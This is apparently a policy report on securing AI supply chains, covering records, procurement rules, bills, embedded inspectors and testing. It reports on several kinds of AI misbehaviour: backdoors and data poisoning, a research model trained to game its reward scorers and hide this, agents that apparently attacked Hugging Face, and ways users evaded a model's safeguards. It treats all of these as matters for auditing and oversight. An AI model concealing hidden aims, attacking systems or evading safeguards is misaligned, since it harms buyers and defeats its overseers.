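| Stage | Record | Tampering it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Provenance: the source of each item, the date and the filters applied | Text from a source that later proves to be poisoned | Poison in a source that everyone still trusts |
| Training and post-training | Code, settings and the data used in each run | An extra dataset or an unexplained run | Harmful examples in an approved dataset |
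| Training and post-training | Access logs | An intruder, or a change by someone with no reason to make it | Harm done by an insider in the course of normal work |
| Training and post-training | Checkpoints: copies of the weights saved along the way | The point at which a known fault appeared | A fault nobody has thought to look for |
| Testing | Complete evaluation results | Lost ability, a political slant, weak resistance to planted instructions | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tried |
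| Packaging | Signed weights | A file that someone altered after signing | Anything in the weights before signing |
| Updates | Version history | The release in which behaviour changed | A harmful change described as routine |

Provenance records are most useful after somebody has found a problem. In the 2025 poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the documents were of similar length, an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But if investigators learned that a foreign intelligence service had altered pages on a particular website in a particular month, a developer with good provenance records could look up whether it had collected those pages and which models had trained on them.

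Post-training data is a better place for an inspector to start than pretraining data, because there is much less of it and it strongly affects behaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secret loyalties, an automated check identified poisoned conversations. A backdoor with a fixed trigger takes far fewer examples, so an inspector would have to search even post-training data with software rather than rely on samples.

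Access logs link each change to an account. They can expose a stolen password, or an employee who opened training data unrelated to their job. They are much less useful against people whose job is to edit that data. Logs also need to record what AI agents do, not just which engineer started them, because agents now write most of the code at some developers. An intruder with enough access can erase the log, so developers have to keep a copy on a machine that the training staff cannot change.

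Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help investigators trace where a fault began. Suppose a buyer finds that a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain region, as CrowdStrike reported of DeepSeek. Investigators could test each checkpoint with the same prompts. If the fault first appears halfway through post-training, they need to search only the data used between that checkpoint and the previous one. If the delivered file has the fault but none of the checkpoints do, someone has probably replaced or altered the file.

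A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check. It protects a buyer from a doctored copy uploaded by a stranger, but it would not have protected Orion's customers, because the hidden code was already in the updates when SolarWinds released them under its own name. A buyer that uses a model on the developer's cloud cannot check a signature and must trust the developer about which version is running.

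The developer produces all of these records, so their value as evidence depends partly on its honesty. A company that has been hacked has good reason to help investigators, and its records may settle the question. A company whose leaders tampered with the model can leave a training run out of its records, but it would then have to make the false records agree with its computing bills, checkpoints and the memories of its staff. An inspector can check some of these against outside sources, such as the cloud provider that rented out the machines.

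### Component inventories and the joint guidance

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a buyer with SBOMs can quickly see which of its products contain that library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets that went into a system. In their joint guidance, the eight countries' cyber agencies tell organisations to require both, or equivalent documents, and to prefer models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations.

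The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the lead author, published the guidance on October 16, 2025 and last updated it on March 5, 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the only American signatory, and the guidance gives no date for when it joined. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases AI Data Security Guidance* describes a separate guide to protecting AI data, which the NSA produced with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners. Both documents are nonbinding advice.

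An inventory would have helped victims of the tampered AI library in 2024 find the affected machines, but it would do little about poisoned web pages. An entry such as "public web text, collected in 2025" describes a clean collection and a poisoned one equally well, and no developer could usefully list billions of pages individually in a document for buyers. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes purpose-built AI inventories as still emerging, as well as methods that would track every change to a dataset since its creation.

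### Statutes, contract clauses and bills

The US defence authorization act for 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, according to the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The policy must cover model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026 on the department's existing practices, including its use of models from foreign countries of concern.

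Section 1513 deals more directly with how models are developed. It orders the department to write a security framework for AI contractors and put its requirements into the department's procurement rules. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the technology covered includes source code, weights, training data, the methods used to develop the model and the software used to evaluate it. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

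That definition covers nearly everything an inspector would want to see, but the section is about protecting these things. A contractor could meet many such requirements by securing its training data, without showing any of it to the government. The framework must also cover monitoring and incident reporting, so the resulting rules may require some disclosure.

Contractors have no new duties under Section 1513 until the department writes those rules. Congress set no deadline for them and asked only for a status update, due on June 16, 2026. The framework is supposed to extend the department's general cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that this scheme began with a provision in the act for 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow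 AI development.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, moved faster. In March, it released the first version of an AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That version would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA dropped the ban in a June revision after industry criticism, issued the final clause on September 28 and put it into effect on October 19. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own regulations and says that formal rulemaking will follow.

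The final clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Much of the clause protects that data, but several provisions also give the agency information about the model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. They must also report any security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.

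The disclosure of foreign modifications is aimed at developers under outside control. It is sensible to ask for because honest companies can answer and lying carries a legal risk. But it is least reliable in the most dangerous case, when a government secretly orders a change, because that government may also forbid the company to mention it.

A contractor may also not know the answer, because many agencies buy AI from a company that has built its product on someone else's model, much as the Pentagon obtained Claude through Palantir. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that such a contractor may depend on the model's provider for information about changes, incidents and foreign modifications, yet remains responsible for supplying it. Contractors have to pass the clause's requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. An executive at the chip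 company Nvidia had told GSA in the summer that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule is reasonable for protecting data, but it leaves a gap in detecting tampering, since a developer can put a backdoor into a model without handling government data.

According to FedScoop, a contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to a fully open model, meaning one whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and data. This exception does not cover models with only published weights. The distinction makes technical sense because outsiders can look for poisoned examples in published data but cannot recover the data from the weights alone.

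Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report regularly on their own security. They introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. It went to the Armed Services Committee and is not law. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would therefore also reach large contractors that build on a frontier developer's model.

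*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists much of what these companies would have to report, including who has access to weights and training, any suspected theft or sabotage, and occasions when a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Companies would confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them material.

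The bill's reporting rules would be well suited to threats from intruders, disloyal staff and misbehaving agents. They would help less with a fault the developer has not noticed, because every deadline starts when the company discovers something. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A 72-hour rule would have allowed it to report as late as 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had told the public.

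The notification system grew out of Senator Gillibrand's earlier Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced in June. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), published by her office, describes a similar duty for frontier contractors to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour. A House draft, by contrast, would let defence staff as well as contractors report problems. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, includes a system that works outside its approved limits or whose performance materially declines. Users may notice these problems before the developer does. Bills of this kind often become law as part of the annual defence authorization act, and Congress was still negotiating the 2027 act in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*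 (2026).

### How much access helps an auditor

Most of these measures give officials documents and test results. Researchers have tried to measure how much more an auditor can find with the weights and the training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it.

The researchers trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the programs that score answers during post-training, then trained it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. One invented flaw was that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. The teams had three days and did not know what they were looking for. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data all found the hidden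 aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal activity, so the result does not show which kind of access a government should ask for first. The training data also contained many documents that openly described the invented flaws, and a careful saboteur would leave far less evidence. Still, Lamerton and Roger's auditors also failed when using prompts alone.

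A buyer that has the weights but no training records is in a weaker position. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, studied this position in its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and cannot see how they were trained. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 23, 2026), uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

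The research teams developed two main ways to find backdoors. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on smaller models and where testers have reference models for comparison. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the test models grew.

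Neither method solves the problem for today's large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could take about 3 × 10²³ forms. A search program can avoid trying them all only if the model's behaviour changes detectably as the program gets close to the trigger. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or a turn in the conversation, with no fixed wording to find.

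The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut just like a deliberate trigger. A government buyer that finds a trigger in a model's weights therefore cannot assume that someone put it there. To tell sabotage from an accident of learning, investigators would need the training data and the records of who chose it.

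Removing a known backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be sure that nothing remained. It may be safer to return to a checkpoint from before the backdoor appeared and retrain without the suspect data. If a government asks developers to keep checkpoints and training records, developers could therefore also use them to repair a compromised model.

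### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

Britain tried supplier inspection on a large scale with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where engineers could examine the products it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official supervised the work and published annual reports.

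The engineers could read Huawei's source code, which most buyers of complex products cannot do, but for years they could not reliably confirm that the equipment ran the same code. To confirm this, they needed to build a product from its source and get the same program that Huawei had installed, and Huawei's build process made this very difficult. They also found poor workmanship. In 2019 the board reported that one product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, in four different versions.

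In both 2018 and 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which any attacker could exploit. Inspection had produced good evidence of carelessness and no evidence of sabotage, but it could not rule out a hidden function. Britain later decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks for reasons that included US sanctions on the company's chip supply.

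If the government runs an AI model itself, an evaluation centre for AI models would have an advantage over the one in Banbury, because it could test the same file that government staff will use and confirm the match with a checksum. It would be harder to confirm that the file came from the training process described in the developer's records. The joint guidance recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components with build instructions so that users can create the model themselves and verify it with a checksum. For a frontier model, the buyer would have to repeat months of training, and small differences in the order of calculations could still produce different weights.

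Inspectors also could not work out how a model behaves by reading its code, as the engineers at Banbury could at least try to do with Huawei's products. An AI evaluation centre with wide access might give the government better evidence about a developer's security and data handling than it has now, but the Huawei experience gives little reason to expect that the centre could certify a model as free of hidden functions.

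### Trade secrets and a new target for spies

Developers object that the records inspectors most need are also the ones competitors most want. Much of the difference between companies' models comes from the mix of training data, the filters and the post-training methods. Agencies employ contractors who also work for rivals, and officials sometimes leave for jobs in industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that a trade-secrets exception to the documentation duties was among the issues when GSA revised its clause in June. Under the final clause, contractors keep ownership of their models and earlier intellectual property, but ownership does little to preserve the value of a secret once it leaks.

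The government could answer much of this objection by inspecting the records on the developer's premises. Officials would search the data on the developer's machines and take away only their findings. This takes up the developer's staff time, and inspectors could still remember what they saw, but it avoids creating a second copy of the data. The government can also ask for sensitive material only when it has a reason. An inventory and a version history would be enough for routine purchases, while a suspected backdoor would justify a search of post-training data.

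Security specialists also worry that a government office holding records from every frontier developer would attract foreign intelligence services. Copies of the weights would be the most valuable target, but documents that seem dull could be useful too. A spy could use the reports required under S. 5601 to learn who has access to each company's weights, and so whom to recruit. The concern is realistic, since the SolarWinds intruders entered nine federal agencies. This risk is an argument for leaving most records with the developers.

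Cryptographic hashes would let the government leave training records with the developer and still detect later changes. At the end of each stage of training, the developer would compute a hash of its records, a short code designed so that nobody can construct a different file with the same code. It would give the government the hash and keep the records. If a dispute arose a year later, inspectors could visit, compute the hash again and compare the two. A hash of a large dataset reveals practically nothing about the contents.

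Developers can also combine the hashes of many documents in pairs, then keep combining the results until a single hash represents the whole collection. A billion documents take about 30 rounds, so the developer can prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing about 30 hashes and none of the other documents. A government could then ask about a suspicious web page without seeing the rest of the data.

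A hash can show that a record has not been changed, but it cannot show that the record was accurate. A company that leaves a poisoned dataset off its list can still deposit a valid hash of the incomplete list. To catch this, inspectors could choose a short stretch of training at random, rerun it from one checkpoint with the listed data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This would take a small fraction of the compute used in a full run. It would probably expose a large unlisted dataset, but because no rerun matches exactly, inspectors might be unable to distinguish the effect of a few hundred hidden documents from ordinary differences between runs.

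### Records that do not explain behaviour

A more basic objection is that even complete and honest records would not explain what a model does. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have planned the refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered, so nobody could have predicted them from the records. The GSA clause reflects this limit. It requires a summary of the steps a system records as it works, such as the documents it retrieved, but, as MeriTalk notes, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

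Records of how a model was made are not enough to predict its behaviour, but for supply chain purposes a government usually has narrower questions, such as whether someone changed the data without authority or whether the delivered file is the one the developer tested. Auditors can use the records to answer such questions even when nobody understands the weights. The records also make tests more useful, because an auditor who knows which data the developer added last knows which subjects to test first.

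They may also create false confidence, because officials who receive a thick file every 90 days may come to treat its arrival as evidence of safety. A few records that inspectors check against one another would give better protection than a large collection that nobody reads.

### Models that no customer has bought

Contracts give a government a view of the products it buys, but developers use their newest models internally before anyone can buy them. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in the Anthropic case, estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, and calls this a loophole in government policy. Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 order on voluntary testing, is aimed at models that developers plan to release to others, and it is unclear how much access the government gets while a model is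 still in development. The export controls that the Commerce Department briefly placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month named only those two models, according to a reportedly leaked copy of the department's letter.

The institute suggests that the government could extend the voluntary testing scheme to internal models, or require companies to give agencies access to a model as soon as it surpasses the company's previous best. The government could also ask for periodic reports on internal models' capabilities and weaknesses and the computing power devoted to them. The institute mainly worries that spies could steal these models or that staff could misuse them. It partly bases its case on the number of foreign nationals at AI companies, which is poor evidence about how any individual employee will behave.

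A stronger reason for a buyer to care about these models is that they help to build later ones. A faulty or compromised internal model is therefore part of the supply chain of the product that the government eventually buys, even if the company never sells the internal model itself. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, which would address this concern directly.

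Procurement rules can give governments some of this visibility. A government could require the AIBOM to list the internal models used to make a product, the work each one did, and the checks that people carried out. It would not need access to the models, so the risk of theft would not grow. Mandatory access would go well beyond what a buyer needs to vet a product, although a government may have other reasons to want it.

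Developers with no government contract are a separate problem. The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, and says the government has no visibility into the company. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed broader reporting rules under President Biden's AI order. According to LexBlog, developers would have had to report on the training of powerful models, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. The rules would have applied whether or not a developer sold anything to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

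Both kinds of reporting rules depend on what the developer knows. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that automated monitors flag. A company in that position could honestly list every internal model that worked on its product without knowing that one of them had altered the training data.

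## Government personnel inside AI companies

Embedded personnel are government staff or independent evaluators who work inside an AI developer, with continuing access to its staff and models. They can learn things missing from the developer's records, which cover only what its staff noticed and chose to write down. For example, they can ask why a training run isn't on the list, listen to engineers argue about whether a model is ready, and see models that never go on sale. Governments have long placed people inside nuclear plants, weapons factories and banks, but no public arrangement yet stations US officials inside a frontier developer.

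### Four different jobs

Proposals to embed government personnel in AI companies often do not specify what those people would do. An inspector checks whether the company follows the rules that bind it, including its own published procedures. A security adviser helps the company keep out spies and thieves. An evaluator measures what a model can do and looks for hidden behaviour. An officer with the power to stop work can halt a training run or a release.

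| Job | Access needed | Reports to | May order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Premises, staff, logs and training records | The agency that enforces the rules | The company to produce documents and answer questions |
| Security adviser | Network plans, vetting procedures and details of break-ins | The company's head of security, with an agreed summary for the government | Nothing |
| Evaluator | The model, including versions without safeguards, and ideally its weights and training data | The company and a government testing body | Nothing |
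| Officer with power to stop work | The others' findings, and advance notice of large training runs and releases | A senior official who must quickly confirm or cancel the order | A temporary halt, on grounds fixed beforehand |

One person could do several of these jobs, but some of them conflict. An engineer who suspects a break-in will tell an adviser sooner if the report cannot lead to a fine. If the adviser is also the inspector, the engineer has a reason to call the company's lawyers first. An officer who can stop work needs little access of their own, but they need firm legal backing because a halt leaves very expensive computers idle.

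None of the four needs to be able to change training data or weights. An official who could change them would be one more insider able to plant a backdoor.

### Nuclear plants, factories and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at American power reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Its rules require the operator to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular plant employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors watch maintenance and control-room work, read the plant's fault reports and send their findings to a regional office.

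A resident inspector cannot personally shut down a reactor, but the commission can because it issues the licence. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commission may modify, suspend or revoke the licence of a plant that breaks the rules. The commission also publishes its enforcement actions, which can damage the operator's reputation.

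Even with inspectors on site, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had, over several years, eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had suspected cracks in that part of the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision.

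In weapons factories, the government's power comes from the contract. The Defense Contract Management Agency keeps staff at large contractors' plants, where quality specialists inspect the work and can refuse goods that do not meet the specification. They report to a contracting officer, who can withhold some payments and, if the contract contains the standard stop-work clause, halt the work for up to 90 days. When the government buys a commercial product, however, it normally relies on the maker's own quality checks. Agencies buy much of their AI commercially, so they would have to negotiate for similar access to AI companies.

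Bank examiners' work is the closest to what an AI inspector would do, because much of it is judging a company's models of its own risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept resident teams at the largest ones. They read loan files, risk reports and board papers, and question staff. When they find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct. More serious findings can lead to a private agreement or a public order, but those decisions go through the examiners' superiors and the agency's lawyers.

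### Approved directors in foreign-owned defence firms

The Pentagon also requires foreign-owned companies that want to do classified work to show that their owners cannot access classified information or interfere with the contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency negotiates an agreement suited to the degree of foreign control.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps some seats on the board of the American subsidiary, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The company nominates these directors and the agency approves them. They must be US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the business. Together with cleared executives, they form a government security committee, which controls visits and electronic contact between the subsidiary and its parent. BAE Systems, the British arms company, runs its American subsidiary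 under such an agreement. A proxy agreement is stricter because the owner hands its votes to approved American citizens and keeps a say only over a few matters, such as selling the business.

The company pays the approved directors, who are not government employees. They owe duties to the company, but they also promise the government that they will enforce the agreement. If they fail to enforce it, the government can withdraw the company's clearance and the classified work that depends on it.

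This arrangement would suit a foreign-owned AI developer whose parent company might receive orders from its own government. It does little about intruders or poisoned datasets, because a director would rarely come across them. The agreements do not apply to an American-owned developer, which has no foreign parent. If that developer holds a facility clearance, as Anthropic did, the same agency can review how it protects classified information, but the clearance gives officials no general right to examine how it trains its models.

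### Silicon Valley Bank and the gap between seeing and acting

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by the Fed's vice chair Michael Barr, found that examiners had seen many of the bank's problems. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

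The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement on its risk management, which they never delivered. The bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk models, which made the danger look smaller without reducing it.

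Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also criticised supervisors for continuing to gather evidence when they should have acted. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. The review also blamed weaker rules for banks of that size. The examiners were a dedicated team at the San Francisco Fed and were not permanently based in the bank's offices, so the case is better evidence about close supervision than about daily presence. Davis-Besse did have resident inspectors, and the agency still hesitated to impose a costly shutdown.

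An AI developer can change its product much faster than a bank can change its bond portfolio. If an embedded inspector needed seven months to get a warning approved, the company might release several new models in the meantime. Any embedding scheme therefore needs a deadline for the agency to either act on a serious finding or record why it will not. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had plenty of access, and such a deadline would have helped them more than more access would have.

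### Testing before release

CAISI, the NIST unit that evaluated DeepSeek, also tests American models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. SecureWorld counts every major US frontier developer as a participant, though Meta is not among the five it names.

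Developers sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what an attacker who bypassed the normal ones could do. Earlier tests of an Anthropic model showed that a user could evade its protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. This testing is valuable, but the developer chooses which model to submit and has usually finished most of the training by then.

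On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking ability. Developers would provide access up to 30 days before sharing a model with "other trusted partners", according to R&D World (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had called for 90 days. A classified benchmark will determine which models count. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

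Even 30 days is long compared with the time between frontier releases. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep tests short, and testers have little time to look for a rare trigger.

The order also aims to work with companies to harden information systems against outside threats and protect American intellectual property from theft, as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). This role is closer to a security adviser's than an inspector's.

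The NSA has a central part in the testing programme and wants a larger one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Having access to a model is different from having staff at the company that made it, because an NSA tester could study every model on the market without meeting the people who chose the training data.

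Outsiders know little about how the programme works. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that officials were preparing with the companies, and reported that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, asked the president to publish the framework. The secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the tests cover, but it also prevents the public from checking what access the companies have agreed to.

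### Evaluators and auditors that companies let in

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that this access would be permanent. The evaluators would check whether staff follow the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine during training whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended (its alignment), according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that they would have access to relevant tools and internal risk assessments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would "do the same".

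Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. But in arguing for giving evaluators the same access as employees, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with that access can look for what the company left out.

The evaluators would do much of the inspector's work as well as the evaluator's, and would see training as it happens, which CAISI's testers normally do not. But they would come from private organisations, and neither company's announcement, as reported, gives them power to stop anything. Each company can also decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement.

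Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The internal team and the auditor both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

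Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies will meet to develop standards. An audit could therefore range from a few interviews to a long search through the training data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because a company can hire its own auditor.

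As publicly described, none of these arrangements places government staff inside a developer. CAISI, the June order and the NSA's request all concern access to models. The September pledges and the accord bring outsiders closer to the work, but those outsiders do not answer to the government.

### Proposals that go further

The think tank IFP makes the clearest call for government personnel on site in a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research. It wants Congress to let CAISI "forward deploy its staff" into frontier companies, where they would learn about major research projects, models in internal use and how each company handles risk. CAISI would have at least $84 million a year, and its head could speak directly to a cabinet member or senior White House official. Such access might have helped Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, whose warnings moved slowly.

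IFP also suggests that CAISI could pay companies to do priority safety and security research. An agency that both funds and inspects a company's monitoring system might be slow to report that the system doesn't work. Separate teams would help, particularly if the inspectors had no part in awarding the money.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would rely on reports from developers rather than on government staff stationed at their companies. According to IFP, developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

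OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI would examine a model before release and recommend changes, but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also require periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, covering matters such as security and powerful models used internally. This would partly close the gap Desai describes, because the government would set the auditors' qualifications.

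The deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely for the agency to finish. It also means that more models are released untested when Congress gives CAISI less money. To address this, OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and making the tests compulsory only when it is ready.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice Anthropic offers as a model for others is "woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, evaluators who check only whether a company keeps its own promises could find no problems while the danger remained.

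### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records, and interviewed specialists. They then sketched four ways to improve security at frontier developers.

| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | A halt to training or release | High |
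| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Assessors accredited by the government | Loss of the authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, with publicity | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to | Mostly the developers themselves | Market pressure only | Low |

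The first and toughest of RAND's oversight models would need a new law. Developers whose AI models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train would face the strictest rules. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and executives, and check whether engineers follow the written security plan. Teams from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would try to break in. Even under this model, no government staff would be based permanently at the company.

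Its example fines show why the power to halt work matters. A critical violation would cost $10 million at first and perhaps $5 million for each further day, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days. If it expected a new model to earn more than that, it might rationally pay the fine and carry on.

Under the second approach, agencies could use a developer's models only after an accredited assessor had tested the developer's security. Models that handle secret intelligence or inform military decisions would face stricter requirements. This approach is the natural choice for supply chain security because the checks become more thorough as the government has more to lose. It would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

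The third model resembles the White House accord, but the consortium would have binding rules for members and a public register of certified models. The fourth is mostly security advice. Officials would share intelligence about attackers and give developers more access to government penetration tests and personnel vetting.

RAND's ratings are judgments based on comparison and interviews, since nobody has tried all four models on AI companies. The evidence for independent checks is stronger. The Pentagon once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found some without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Health regulators found similar problems when they audited organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

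All four models mainly concern theft, misuse and tampering. A company could pass every security inspection and still train a hidden limit into its AI system, so a buyer worried about the company's own choices would also need an evaluator.

### What an embedded person might find

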